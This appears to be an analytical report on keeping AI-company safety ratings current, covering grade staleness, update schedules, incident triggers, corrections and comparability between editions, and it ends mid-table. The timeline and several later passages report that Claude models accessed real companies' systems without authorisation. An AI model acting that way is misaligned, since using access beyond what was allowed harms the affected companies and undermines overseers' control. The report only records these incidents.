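- **June:** The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over concerns about their cyberattack abilities. The block was in place by 12 June and ended on 30 June, according to AFP's report on NDTV.
- **July:** OpenAI, xAI and Meta released GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners so that officials could assess its capabilities, as Hiscott and colleagues reported.
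- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models accessed real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos.
- **10 November:** Anthropic announced that it had reached the AI research threshold in its framework.
- **November:** Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until January to improve its security and safeguards.

The postponement might raise Anthropic's grade and the July incidents might lower it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. A reviewer might see that number as a sign of diligence or of how weak the systems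 had been.

The November announcement shows that moving a cut-off by one day can change the evidence a rater records. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a rater with a cut-off of 9 November would have recorded only the more reassuring statement.

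### Changes that would affect a grade

A new version makes a grade wrong only if a reviewer who had graded the old version would have to change any mark after reading the new one.

Version 3.1 mostly clarified the wording. Version 3.0 had set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic said readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive, and that it had meant faster improvement in capabilities. The two can differ greatly, because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The policy's current example starts with a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, a gain of 9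 × 9, or 81 times.

Version 3.1 also made clear that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, a freedom Anthropic said it already had under version 3.0. This does not commit Anthropic to pausing, so a reviewer would have little reason to change a mark for it. The clearer threshold might earn a slightly higher mark from a rater that rewards precision. Anthropic's descriptions of that change differ slightly. It wrote on its website that the change did not significantly affect the substance, but in the policy's log that it involved "some substantive changes".

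Version 3.0 would require a new grade. Under the previous policy, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. FLI's reviewers called the industry's retreat from pause commitments a "moving goalpost", and FLI asked Anthropic to reverse its part in it. But version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, so a reviewer would need to reconsider several marks, some of which might rise.

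Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. Version 3.4 was numbered as a minor update, but it changed the test for the AI research threshold. Four months later, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. Anthropic now treats the threshold as crossed only if AI is speeding up overall progress, not if it is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

A redline, a copy of a document with every change marked, makes the test quick to apply. Anthropic lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not 3.0, so a rater has to read that version in full.

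### Measuring staleness

Three simple figures capture most of what a reader needs to know about how far a grade has aged:

- **Grade age** is the number of days since the evidence cut-off. Counting from publication would hide the lag.
- **Share of documents replaced** is the number of graded documents that have a newer version, divided by the number of graded documents.
- **Newer flagships** is the number of models released since the cut-off that the rater could now choose to represent the company.

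On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's C+ was still its latest grade from the Future of Life Institute. It was 182 days old, or 148 days if counted from publication.

Suppose the grade rested on five documents that were in force on 3 June: the framework, the safety roadmap, the most recent Risk Report, the usage policy and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Document | Status on 2 December 2026 | Replaced? |
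|---|---|---|
| Framework, version 3.3 | Version 3.4 in effect from 8 July | Yes |
| Risk Report | New report in August | Yes |
| Safety roadmap | Anthropic removed a completed goal on 19 October | Yes |
| Usage policy | Revised policy in effect from 12 November | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 system card | Still describes that model | No |

Anthropic had replaced four of the five documents (80%), but not all of the changes matter equally. Protos focused on the revised usage policy's ban on extreme cruelty towards Claude, which would hardly affect a grade for protecting people from AI. If that were the only change to the policy, three of the five documents (60%) would have relevant changes.

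The roadmap needs a closer look because a goal can be removed for good or bad reasons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company removed its goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards because it had met the goal early, on 6 October. A rater who compared only the current roadmap with June's might think Anthropic had dropped a promise.

By 2 December, Anthropic had at least two newer candidate models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.2. Counting models with restricted access would add a third, Mythos 5. The other leading developers also had newer models. Two of the models below, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, appear in Gray Swan's December tracker.

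| Company | Main model in FLI's July 2026 evidence | Newer models by 2 December include |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Fable 5, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 to 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |

None of these three figures covers a company's conduct, and each has other weaknesses. Age rises at the same rate whether a company has changed nothing or rewritten everything. The share of documents replaced depends on how many minor documents the rater includes. A company that disliked its grade could also publish trivial revisions and then dismiss the grade as out of date, so a rater should publish the share of relevant changes too. The number of newer flagships makes developers with frequent small releases look more changed than those with rare large ones.

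They also don't show whether the overall grade would change. FLI's safety frameworks domain counts for a sixth of the total. If a revision lowered Anthropic's score there by a full point, its overall score would fall only from 2.66 to 2.49, still a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 in July was just short of a C+. If a better framework raised its grade in that domain by one step, from C+ to B-, its overall score would rise to about 2.35, enough for a C+. A stale document therefore matters most when a company is close to a grade boundary, and readers can tell how close it is only if the rater publishes the score as well as the letter.

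### What to print beside a grade

Each grade should carry a short label giving the evidence cut-off, the versions of the main documents and the models covered. For Anthropic's July 2026 grade it might look like this, assuming that reviewers read the framework in force at the cut-off:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grade | C+ (2.66) |
| Evidence cut-off | 3 June 2026 |
| Published | 7 July 2026 |
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3, in effect from 26 May 2026 |
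| Main model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Other models used as evidence | Claude Opus 4.6, for human uplift trials |
| Changes as of 2 December 2026 | Framework revised once; at least two newer flagships; AI research threshold reached; three unauthorised-access incidents disclosed |

Everything except the last row stays fixed, so it can go in the printed report. The last row belongs on the rater's website, where the rater can update it without changing the grade. The label should appear beside the grade rather than in a footnote, because people share grades as screenshots and tables, which may leave footnotes out. Where space is short, "C+ (evidence to 3 June 2026)" is enough to warn readers that they may need to check for newer evidence.

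Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a useful model for the longer version. It has separate sections on changes to the framework since the previous report, coverage dates, and models Anthropic has not released. A rater could put the same information at the start of every company's entry, with a link to a saved copy of each document as it stood on the cut-off date. Anyone who doubted a grade could then read the text the reviewers had read, even if the company had since taken it down.

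## Choosing how often to update

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took 87 days to produce its July 2026 grades, counting from the day it chose the companies. At that pace, two editions a year take 174 days and four would take 348, leaving 17 days a year with no edition in progress. Publishing more often gives readers fresher grades, but it costs more and requires more work from reviewers and companies.

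### Three schedules and the work they take

FLI publishes fixed editions, in which it grades every company at once. The Future of Life Institute report gives the dates for the latest one:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Staff take the leaderboard used to choose companies | – |
| 20 April | Staff send companies the survey | 9 |
| 3 June | Staff close the evidence and give it to reviewers | 44 |
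| 7 July | FLI publishes the grades | 34 |

Staff had 333 entries to fill, one for each of 37 indicators at each of nine companies, and the finished grading sheets run to 85 pages. More staff could fill the entries faster, but companies would still need time to answer the survey, and the seven outside experts would still need time to read the evidence.

In return, reviewers see all the companies side by side with the same cut-off, and readers know roughly when to expect the next grades. Stanford's transparency index lacks the second advantage because its editions have come out 7 and then 19 months apart. A reader who finds an 18-month-old score can't tell whether a new edition is late or the researchers have stopped updating the index.

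A rater can instead keep one page and edit it whenever something changes. This approach suits SaferAI's ratings site because each score refers to one document, and Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed to track companies as frameworks change. Their assessment took four researchers, with one scoring three of the four dimensions, another scoring governance, and two reviewing everything.

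Updating ratings continuously can take more work than publishing a yearly edition. Anthropic has revised its framework 8 times in 1,023 days, or 2.9 times a year. If all twelve companies did the same, SaferAI would have 34 new versions to review each year. Rescoring each one in full would mean about 2,200 scores, nearly three times the 780 in the original assessment. Most revisions affect only a few criteria, so the real work would be much smaller, but someone would still have to read every version to find out which criteria it affects. The known updates to SaferAI's ratings came 9 and 12 months apart, closer to a yearly schedule than to continuous updating.

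The remaining option is an off-cycle update, which changes a grade between editions in response to an event. It takes little work when nothing happens, but the rater needs people available all year and a rule for which events trigger an update. FLI's methodology has no procedure for off-cycle updates.

### What happened to AI Lab Watch

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Zach Stein-Perlman described his scorecard as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me". Working alone let him respond faster than a panel could. Anthropic's rewritten framework took effect on 15 October 2024, and he published his reactions the next day.

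It also made the work uneven. Stein-Perlman published nine posts in *AI Lab Watch*, the newsletter that accompanies the site, between 27 May and 4 November 2024, then none for 165 days, during which Anthropic revised its framework again. He resumed in April 2025 and replaced the whole scorecard the next month. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he also announced a second site, on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, and expected to add "lots more content" to it in June.

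According to FLI, updates to the second site stopped on 1 September 2025 and updates to the scorecard on 15 September, less than four months after the rebuilt version went up. Anthropic has since put five new versions of its framework into effect.

FLI uses the site's list of safety research. For its July 2026 edition, it had to add everything published since the site's last update, as well as research from companies the site had never covered. A rating that depends on one person needs a second person with access to the site and the evidence, and a plan for what readers will see if neither has time to update it.

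### How likely a framework is to have changed

To estimate how much a shorter update interval helps, suppose a company revises its framework at random, r times a day on average, regardless of when it last did so. The chance of no revision in t days is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rt).

Readers may look up a grade on any day between one cut-off and the next, T days later. Averaging the chance over all those days gives:

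**Chance of a revision since the cut-off = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)**

At Anthropic's long-run rate of 8 revisions in 1,023 days, r is 0.0078 per day. With editions six months (182.5 days) apart, rT is 1.43 and the chance is 47%. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic made 4 revisions in 134 days, about one a month. At that rate and with the same gap between editions, rT is 5.45 and the chance is 82%.

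These figures are too low for real readers, who can't see a grade until the rater publishes it. If the publication lag is L days, the grade is already L days old when it appears and T + L days old when the next one replaces it. The formula becomes:

**1 − e^(−rL) × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)**

The table uses FLI's latest lag of 34 days.

| Time between editions | Long-run rate, no lag | Long-run rate, 34-day lag | 2026 rate, no lag | 2026 rate, 34-day lag |
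|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 32% | 34% | 76% |
| 3 months | 29% | 45% | 66% | 88% |
| 6 months | 47% | 59% | 82% | 93% |
| 12 months | 67% | 75% | 91% | 97% |

Lag matters more as editions become more frequent. At the 2026 rate of revision, there is a 64% chance that Anthropic has revised its framework by the day the grades come out. Publishing monthly instead of every six months would require six times as many editions, but without a shorter lag it would cut the chance of a revision only from 93% to 76%.

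An approach that takes less work is to check each framework once a week and post a note beside the grade within seven days of the check, so T and L are both 7 days. The chance that a reader sees a grade with no warning of a newer framework drops from 59% to 8% at the long-run rate, and from 93% to 27% at the 2026 rate. Readers can't tell from the note whether the grade would change, but they know to look at the newer framework.

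**Anthropic's revisions come in bursts rather than at random.** The formula therefore overstates the problem, because the first revision in a burst puts a reader's grade out of date and the others make no further difference. Using the actual gaps between the eight revisions, with a cut-off on a random day in the 1,023-day period, gives 42% for a six-month interval, compared with 47% from the formula. The 2026 rate is also a poor forecast, because it is measured from the day of a complete rewrite and a company is likely to correct a new document several times in the first few months.

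**Many revisions don't matter.** If only half of Anthropic's revisions would change a mark, r halves and the six-month figure falls from 47% to 29%. Halving r has the same effect as halving T, so a rater who can quickly dismiss trivial revisions gains as much as one who publishes twice as often.

The calculation also covers only one document at one company, so applying Anthropic's rate to the other developers would be a guess. It doesn't cover new models or incidents.

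### The case for updating less often

One objection to frequent grades is that reviewers' disagreements can be larger than any change in a company's behaviour. Between December 2025 and July 2026 the top three companies hardly moved:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
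| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagree. Suppose four reviewers grade each of the six domains, for 24 grades per company. If one reviewer lowers one grade by one step, usually 0.3, the overall score falls by 0.3 ÷ 24, or 0.0125. Two or three such changes would explain OpenAI's fall of 0.03, which lowered its letter grade. A new reviewer joined the panel for that edition, and that alone might have caused the fall.

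DeepSeek's fall of 0.55, by contrast, probably reflects a change in the company, the evidence or the criteria, because a fall that large would take a drop of almost two steps in all 24 grades.

Waiting a year between editions would give real changes more time to become large enough to notice, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement. A better remedy is for FLI to change a company's letter grade only when its score is at least 0.05 past the boundary. Under this rule, OpenAI, at 0.02 below, would have kept its C+. The drawback is that two companies with the same score could have different letters because of their earlier grades, so FLI would need to explain the rule beside the table and keep publishing the scores.

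This rule would affect many of the grades, because five of the nine scores in July (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's) were within 0.05 of a boundary.

If a rating comes out too often, journalists may also stop writing about it, and companies may stop caring about their grades. FLI's record gives little support for this so far. The Future of Life Institute page names six outlets that covered the 2024 edition and eleven for each of the July and December 2025 editions. These lists are weak evidence, since FLI chooses which outlets to name and ends each list with "and more", but they suggest that a second edition within six months did not put journalists off. Axios led its July 2026 article with companies' retreat from safety pledges and gave the grades further down. A new edition is more likely to get coverage if it has something new to report, and a rater with nothing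 new can skip the press release.

Companies may also tire of surveys. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's press release for the December edition, reported that five companies had taken part. Five also took part in July 2026, but xAI dropped out for the first time since the first edition, so at least one company that had not answered in December must have answered in July. The response rate fell from five in eight to five in nine only because Mistral joined the index and did not answer.

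Cooperation with Stanford's index fell by more than half after a gap of 19 months, so the long wait did not prevent a decline. The comparison with FLI is rough because Stanford's researchers ask developers for a full report.

Shortening the surveys would probably help more than running them less often. Sixteen of FLI's questions are about whistleblowing policies, and a company can answer those once a year. For the edition in between, FLI could send each company its previous answers and ask it to mark what has changed.

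The strongest argument for a slower schedule is that rushed assessments are worse. Anthropic said it extended the interval between rounds of model tests from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic also said that finishing one round three days late had given it time to improve the tests. A company has its own reasons to want less frequent tests, but the point about haste is sound and applies to reviewers as well, since an expert who has two weeks to read nine companies' evidence will miss more than one who has a month.

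That argument supports infrequent full reviews, but not leaving a grade unmarked for six months after a company replaces the document it is based on. Anthropic's current framework has separate rules for scheduled reviews and for changes between them. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a third-party review of Anthropic's compliance about once a year. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

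A rater could combine a panel review twice a year with quick staff checks in between. Only five of the nine companies FLI rates have published frameworks. If all five revised them as often as Anthropic does, staff would have about 14 new versions to read a year, or one every 26 days.

### Deadlines in law

A rater can schedule updates around the deadlines in frontier AI laws. The table lists the main deadlines in California's SB-53, signed in September 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

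| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| SB-53: review the framework and update it if appropriate | At least once a year | The public, if the text changes |
| SB-53: publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | The public |
| SB-53: send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State officials |
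| SB-53: report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Authorities, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU code: assess whether the framework is still adequate | At least every 12 months | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code: send updates to the framework | Within five business days of confirming them | The AI Office |
| EU code: update the report on a developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions such as an unchanged model | The AI Office |

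The 30-day deadline is the most useful to raters because it comes with the kind of published reason Stelling and colleagues ask for. However, a company could apply a new policy for up to 30 days before anyone outside the company knows about it. A weekly check won't find a change the company hasn't published, so the rater should record both the date of the change and the date it became public.

The deadlines may also apply to a different document from the one a rater grades. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so the yearly review under SB-53 may cover only its Frontier Compliance Framework. A rater who grades the Responsible Scaling Policy would have to monitor the framework too, since a change in one may explain or contradict the other.

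Most of the European deadlines produce nothing that outsiders can read in full. A rater can still use its survey to ask each company when it last sent an update to the AI Office. A company that refuses to give even that date is less open than it needs to be.

FLI already gives its reviewers the relevant parts of SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as background, but does not use them to set grades. If companies or the state published the results of audits required by state law, raters could review a grade after each audit. Aligning the whole schedule with one law would be a mistake, because the Chinese companies in the index have different rules and deadlines.

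### Outlooks, watch lists and yearly reviews

Credit rating agencies have the same problem as safety raters, since a borrower's finances can change at any time but a full review takes weeks. They deal with it by publishing signals about a rating without changing the rating itself.

S&P Global Ratings gives each long-term rating a positive, negative, stable or developing outlook, where developing means the rating could go up or down. The outlook shows the likely direction over up to two years for stronger borrowers and generally up to one year for weaker ones. When a specific event leads S&P to see at least a 50% chance of a change within 90 days, it puts the rating on a list called CreditWatch. European law also requires agencies to review ratings at least once a year, and government ratings at least every six months.

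For safety ratings, a watch label would help most after serious incidents. On 30 July 2026, 23 days after FLI published its grades, Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access to real companies' systems. FLI could have marked Anthropic's C+ "under review since 30 July" that week and reported a decision within 90 days, by 28 October. In December, the C+ still appeared without any qualification.

An outlook suits slower trends. If a company has announced that it will publish its first framework, or has dissolved a safety team, reviewers could add a positive or negative outlook to show readers that the next grade may differ. The outlook needs a stated reason and an end date, otherwise reviewers could use it to hint at grades they aren't willing to give.

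Credit agencies can also be slow to downgrade: they kept Enron, the energy company, at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A watch label lets a rater look responsive while putting off an unpopular decision, so the 90-day limit should be strict. If reviewers haven't reached a decision by then, the rater should say so and replace the grade with "suspended" until they do.

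Credit rating agencies can also often learn what happened soon after an event, because borrowers usually pay for their ratings and give the agency private information. A safety rater may have to wait for a court case or a journalist's report. That is a reason for safety raters to keep their lists of triggers shorter and to use "no decision yet" more often.

### Events that should trigger an update

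A rater with a small staff and an outside panel could adopt the draft in the table below. Each event has a deadline and someone to check it, so the rater doesn't decide after the fact whether to react.

| Event | Who checks | Deadline | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes a new version of its framework | One staff member compares the texts, and a second checks any weakened promise | Note in 7 days, decision in 30 | No change; updated label; new grade for the framework |
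| Company releases a new flagship model | Staff | Note in 7 days | Model added to the label; full grading in the next edition |
| Company releases a model without a system card | Staff | Note on the next working day, second check after 30 days | Zero for release-day documentation; partial credit if a card appears |
| Serious incident involving the company's models | Staff confirm the facts, then reviewers for the affected domain | Watch label in 5 working days, decision in 90 days | Grade confirmed, lowered or suspended |
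| Company says a model or its research has reached a danger threshold | Reviewers for risk assessment and safety frameworks | 30 days | New outlook; new grade if promised safeguards are missing |
| Investigation or court case ends | Staff, then the reviewers who considered the case | 30 days | Evidence confirmed, revised or withdrawn |
| Change of ownership | Staff | Date the deal closes | New boundary; old grade kept or closed |
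| Someone reports an error | A staff member who didn't prepare the entry | Reply in 5 working days, decision in 14 days | Correction, or an explanation of why there is none |

Updates triggered by incidents tend to penalise companies that disclose them. Anthropic disclosed its July incidents itself, and a company that hid a similar incident would have kept its grade. To reduce this bias, when one company reports an incident, the rater should search for the same kind of incident at every company and count prompt disclosure in a company's favour. Disclosure could then raise a company's grade for information sharing while the incident lowers its grade for current harms.

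Good news should also be able to trigger an update. If only bad news does, grades will tend to fall between editions and recover when the panel meets, because of the update rule rather than how companies behave. For example, a company that publishes its first framework should get its new grade for that domain within 30 days.

When some grades are updated between editions, the grades no longer share a cut-off date, and a table that mixes updated and older grades could put companies in the wrong order. The ranked table should therefore keep the grades from the last edition, while a company's own page shows the updated grade and its date. A small mark in the table can point readers to the update.

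Someone has to define a serious incident before one happens. A workable test is whether people died or were seriously hurt, a model gained access to systems without permission, or a safeguard failed for many users at once. Any rule will leave out something important, so any two reviewers together should also be able to start a review if they publish their reason.

### Correcting errors and publishing replies

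FLI is a careful rater, but its July 2026 report contains mistakes. The main table gives OpenAI a C, while the summary of results lists "C+, 2.28". The table is right, because 2.28 is a C on FLI's scale. Another passage refers to "eight companies" and then names nine, probably because the staff reused text from the previous edition. Neither mistake affects a grade, though a journalist could easily quote the wrong one for OpenAI. FLI publishes an email address for corrections but no deadline for dealing with them.

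Errors need different treatment depending on where they arise:

- **Text or arithmetic.** Staff can fix these on the day they find them and record the old and new wording in a public list.
- **Evidence.** If an entry is false, staff should show the corrected version to the reviewers who graded that domain and ask whether they would change their grade. Staff shouldn't decide for them.
- **Judgement.** A company that thinks a reviewer was too harsh has not found an error. The rater can publish its objection and consider the argument for the next edition.

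Small errors in the evidence can change a company's letter grade. If a correction raised Anthropic's grade in one domain by 0.3, its overall score would rise by 0.05 to 2.71 and its letter grade would go from a C+ to a B-. The rater should therefore recalculate the whole entry after any correction and, if a letter grade or rank has changed, tell journalists who covered the edition.

Companies should have a chance to find errors before publication. European law requires a credit rating agency to tell a borrower its rating and the main reasons at least one full working day before publishing, so that the borrower can point out factual mistakes. Safety raters could give companies five working days, because safety files are longer. They should send only the evidence, not the grade, because a company that sees its grade in advance may spend that time lobbying for a better one or preparing a rebuttal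 for the press.

A company's reply to a draft can correct the facts as of the cut-off but can't add later conduct. If Meta showed that it had published a policy in May, before the cut-off, the entry should change. If it published the policy in June, after seeing the draft, the policy should wait for the next edition or an off-cycle update. If a company makes a claim but won't let the rater publish it, the claim shouldn't count for or against the company, because readers couldn't check it.

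The rater should print each company's reply beside its grade, up to a fixed length, and mark companies that didn't send one. Replies would add to the survey answers, which FLI already publishes in full, because companies answer the survey before they know what the reviewers think. Readers may give too much weight to a polished reply from a company with a large communications team, but they can at least compare it with the evidence on the same page.

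### Retiring a rating

A rater may need to retire one company's grade, one document's score, or the whole rating. Each can stay online as a record, as long as readers won't mistake it for a current judgement.

Companies leave a rating when they stop meeting its criteria. A grace period like the extra edition FLI gave DeepSeek is sensible, because without it a company could enter and leave the index with every change on a leaderboard. It also stops a company from escaping a bad grade by briefly falling behind. After one extra edition, the rater should close the entry, give the reason and archive the final grade with its dates.

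When a company replaces a graded document, the existing score applies only to the old version. SaferAI's 34% for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework is still useful for measuring later changes, but it should always appear with the version number. The main table should show "not yet scored" for the current version until SaferAI has scored it.

Rating projects usually end without an announcement, because the people who would write one have moved on to other work. Raters can solve this by setting an expiry date in advance. Each grade could carry a line such as "valid until 31 January 2027", and the website could replace the grade with "expired" on that day unless someone renews it. This would have worked for AI Lab Watch without any effort from Stein-Perlman after September 2025.

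Under the revision formula, the chance that a framework has changed reaches 75% after 1.39 ÷ r days, which is 177 days at Anthropic's long-run rate and 46 days at its 2026 rate. Six months from the cut-off is therefore a reasonable limit for a grade that nobody has checked since. A rater that checks every week and marks each revision could extend the limit to a year, but should then ask the panel to review the grade even if no trigger has occurred.

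## Keeping editions comparable when the criteria change

FLI has never published two editions of its index with the same indicators, companies and reviewers, so a company's grade can change even when the company has done nothing differently. An industry average can also change because another company has joined the index (a composition effect). Raters sometimes need to change their criteria because new risks appear and old tests stop working, but they can do it in a way that lets readers see why a grade or average changed.

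### When only the document changes

Ratings are easiest to compare when the criteria stay the same while a company rewrites its framework. SaferAI used 65 criteria both in its July 2025 ratings and in the paper by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic scored 35% the first time and 34% the second, Meta 22% and 21%, and Google DeepMind 20% both times.

Google DeepMind had published a third version of its framework in between. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that the company was covering more kinds of risk and refining how it assesses them. SaferAI updated its ratings the following month. Its practice of rescoring revised frameworks suggests that the score in the paper is for the September version. If so, the revision did not change the rounded total.

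When an overall score combines many criteria, a change in one has little effect on it. The average criterion makes up about 1.5% of SaferAI's total, so raising one from 0% to 50% adds about 0.8 points. Gains can also cancel losses, so a company that adds a new risk to its list and loosens its wording on pausing might keep the same total. A rater should therefore publish which criteria scores changed as well as the total.

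Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments vaguer or weaker, which affected scores. xAI's final framework, for example, left out specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Suppose this change cut the scores on two criteria from 50% to 10%, and each criterion made up a tenth of the risk analysis dimension. The dimension would fall by 8 points and the overall score by 2. A reader who saw only the 2-point fall would probably ignore it, even though the company had removed the numbers that outsiders could have used to check its conduct.

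Anthropic's score probably fell by one point because SaferAI rescored the same text, not because of anything the company did. The dates suggest that SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework both times. If so, readers should treat changes of a point or so as noise.

FLI's grade for Google DeepMind's framework changed much more, rising three steps from a D+ in July 2025 to a C+ in December. The four indicators had the same titles in both editions, but FLI had changed its procedure. In July it wrote that this part of the index "imports" SaferAI's assessment. In December it wrote that it used SaferAI's indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers, two of whom were new. Some of the improvement may be real, since Google DeepMind had published a longer framework, but SaferAI's score stayed at 20%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the changes in reviewers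 and procedure.

### A new scale and a new scope

SaferAI's first ratings are harder to compare with its later ones because it made them before narrowing its scope to written frameworks. In that October 2024 edition, SaferAI graded six companies on how they tested their models for flaws and on their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risk, according to TIME's article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

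Press coverage of the 2025 ratings reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in 2024, and that OpenAI overtook Google for second place. Neither statement shows that a company became less careful. Under the 2024 method, research and testing could earn credit directly. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored comparatively low in 2025, despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments.

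The change of scope could also help a company. xAI scored 0 out of 5 in 2024 and 18% in 2025. Converting both scores to percentages gives an 18-point improvement, but the two scores measure different things. xAI had published a draft framework in the meantime, so SaferAI had something to grade.

Readers may not notice that the scope has changed. Semafor wrote that 100% on the 2025 scale meant a company had implemented its safety measures in an exemplary way, although SaferAI was scoring written commitments. When a rater changes both what it grades and the scale it uses, it should start a new series and publish no trend for that edition. It can still say that a company is weak under both methods, as xAI was.

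### New indicators and new companies at once

Scores in Stanford's transparency index are comparable between 2023 and 2024, when the researchers kept the same 100 indicators. The 2025 edition also has 100 indicators, but its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

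Four of the 13 companies were new in 2025: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average for the other nine is:

**(13 × 41 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) ÷ 9 = 447 ÷ 9 ≈ 50**

The published 41 is rounded, so the exact answer lies between 48.9 and 50.4. Leaving out the newcomers removes about 9 of the 17 points. A headline that AI companies had become 17 points less transparent would have overstated the drop by at least half.

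The remaining 8 points aren't a reliable measure either, because the 2024 average includes developers that the researchers did not score again in 2025. A proper comparison needs the 2024 scores of the same nine companies. Of those nine, seven scored lower in 2025 and two, Writer and IBM, scored significantly higher. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than 10 each. The three largest losses total 80 points, enough to lower the nine-company average by almost 9.

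Evidence collection also changed. Mistral and Anthropic prepared reports on themselves in 2024, but the researchers had to prepare them in 2025. This may have contributed to Mistral's fall, since a company knows best where it has disclosed something, but it can't be the whole explanation because Anthropic lost fewer than 10 points in the same situation. The researchers also used an AI agent to look for disclosures they had overlooked, which would tend to raise the scores of companies that hadn't submitted a report.

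When criteria change, rankings of the same companies remain more comparable than their scores. If the questions become equally harder for every company, scores fall but the order stays the same. Stanford CRFM reports that among the six companies it scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. Equally harder questions would not cause this reversal, but new questions that suited some companies better than others could contribute to it. The reversal is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the companies' relative transparency changed.

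SaferAI estimates that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%. This "peer ceiling" also depends on which companies are rated. It is the average of 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for risk identification and 28% for risk analysis. Adding a thirteenth company could raise the ceiling but never lower it, while the median could move either way. A growing gap between the median and the ceiling could therefore result solely from SaferAI adding companies.

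The ceiling can fall if a leading company weakens its policy. For example, only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer, so if it abolished the post, the ceiling for that criterion would drop for every company.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, is dated 11 December 2024. FLI has changed all three parts of the index in each edition since.

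| Edition | Indicators | Change in indicators | Companies | Reviewers | Reviewers from the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | – | 6 | 7 | – |
| July 2025 | 33 | New, shorter list | 7 (DeepSeek joined) | 6 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 2 dropped, 4 added | 8 (Alibaba Cloud joined) | 8 | 6 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 2 added | 9 (Mistral joined) | 7 | 6 |

Here are the scores from all four editions, with two averages:

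| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
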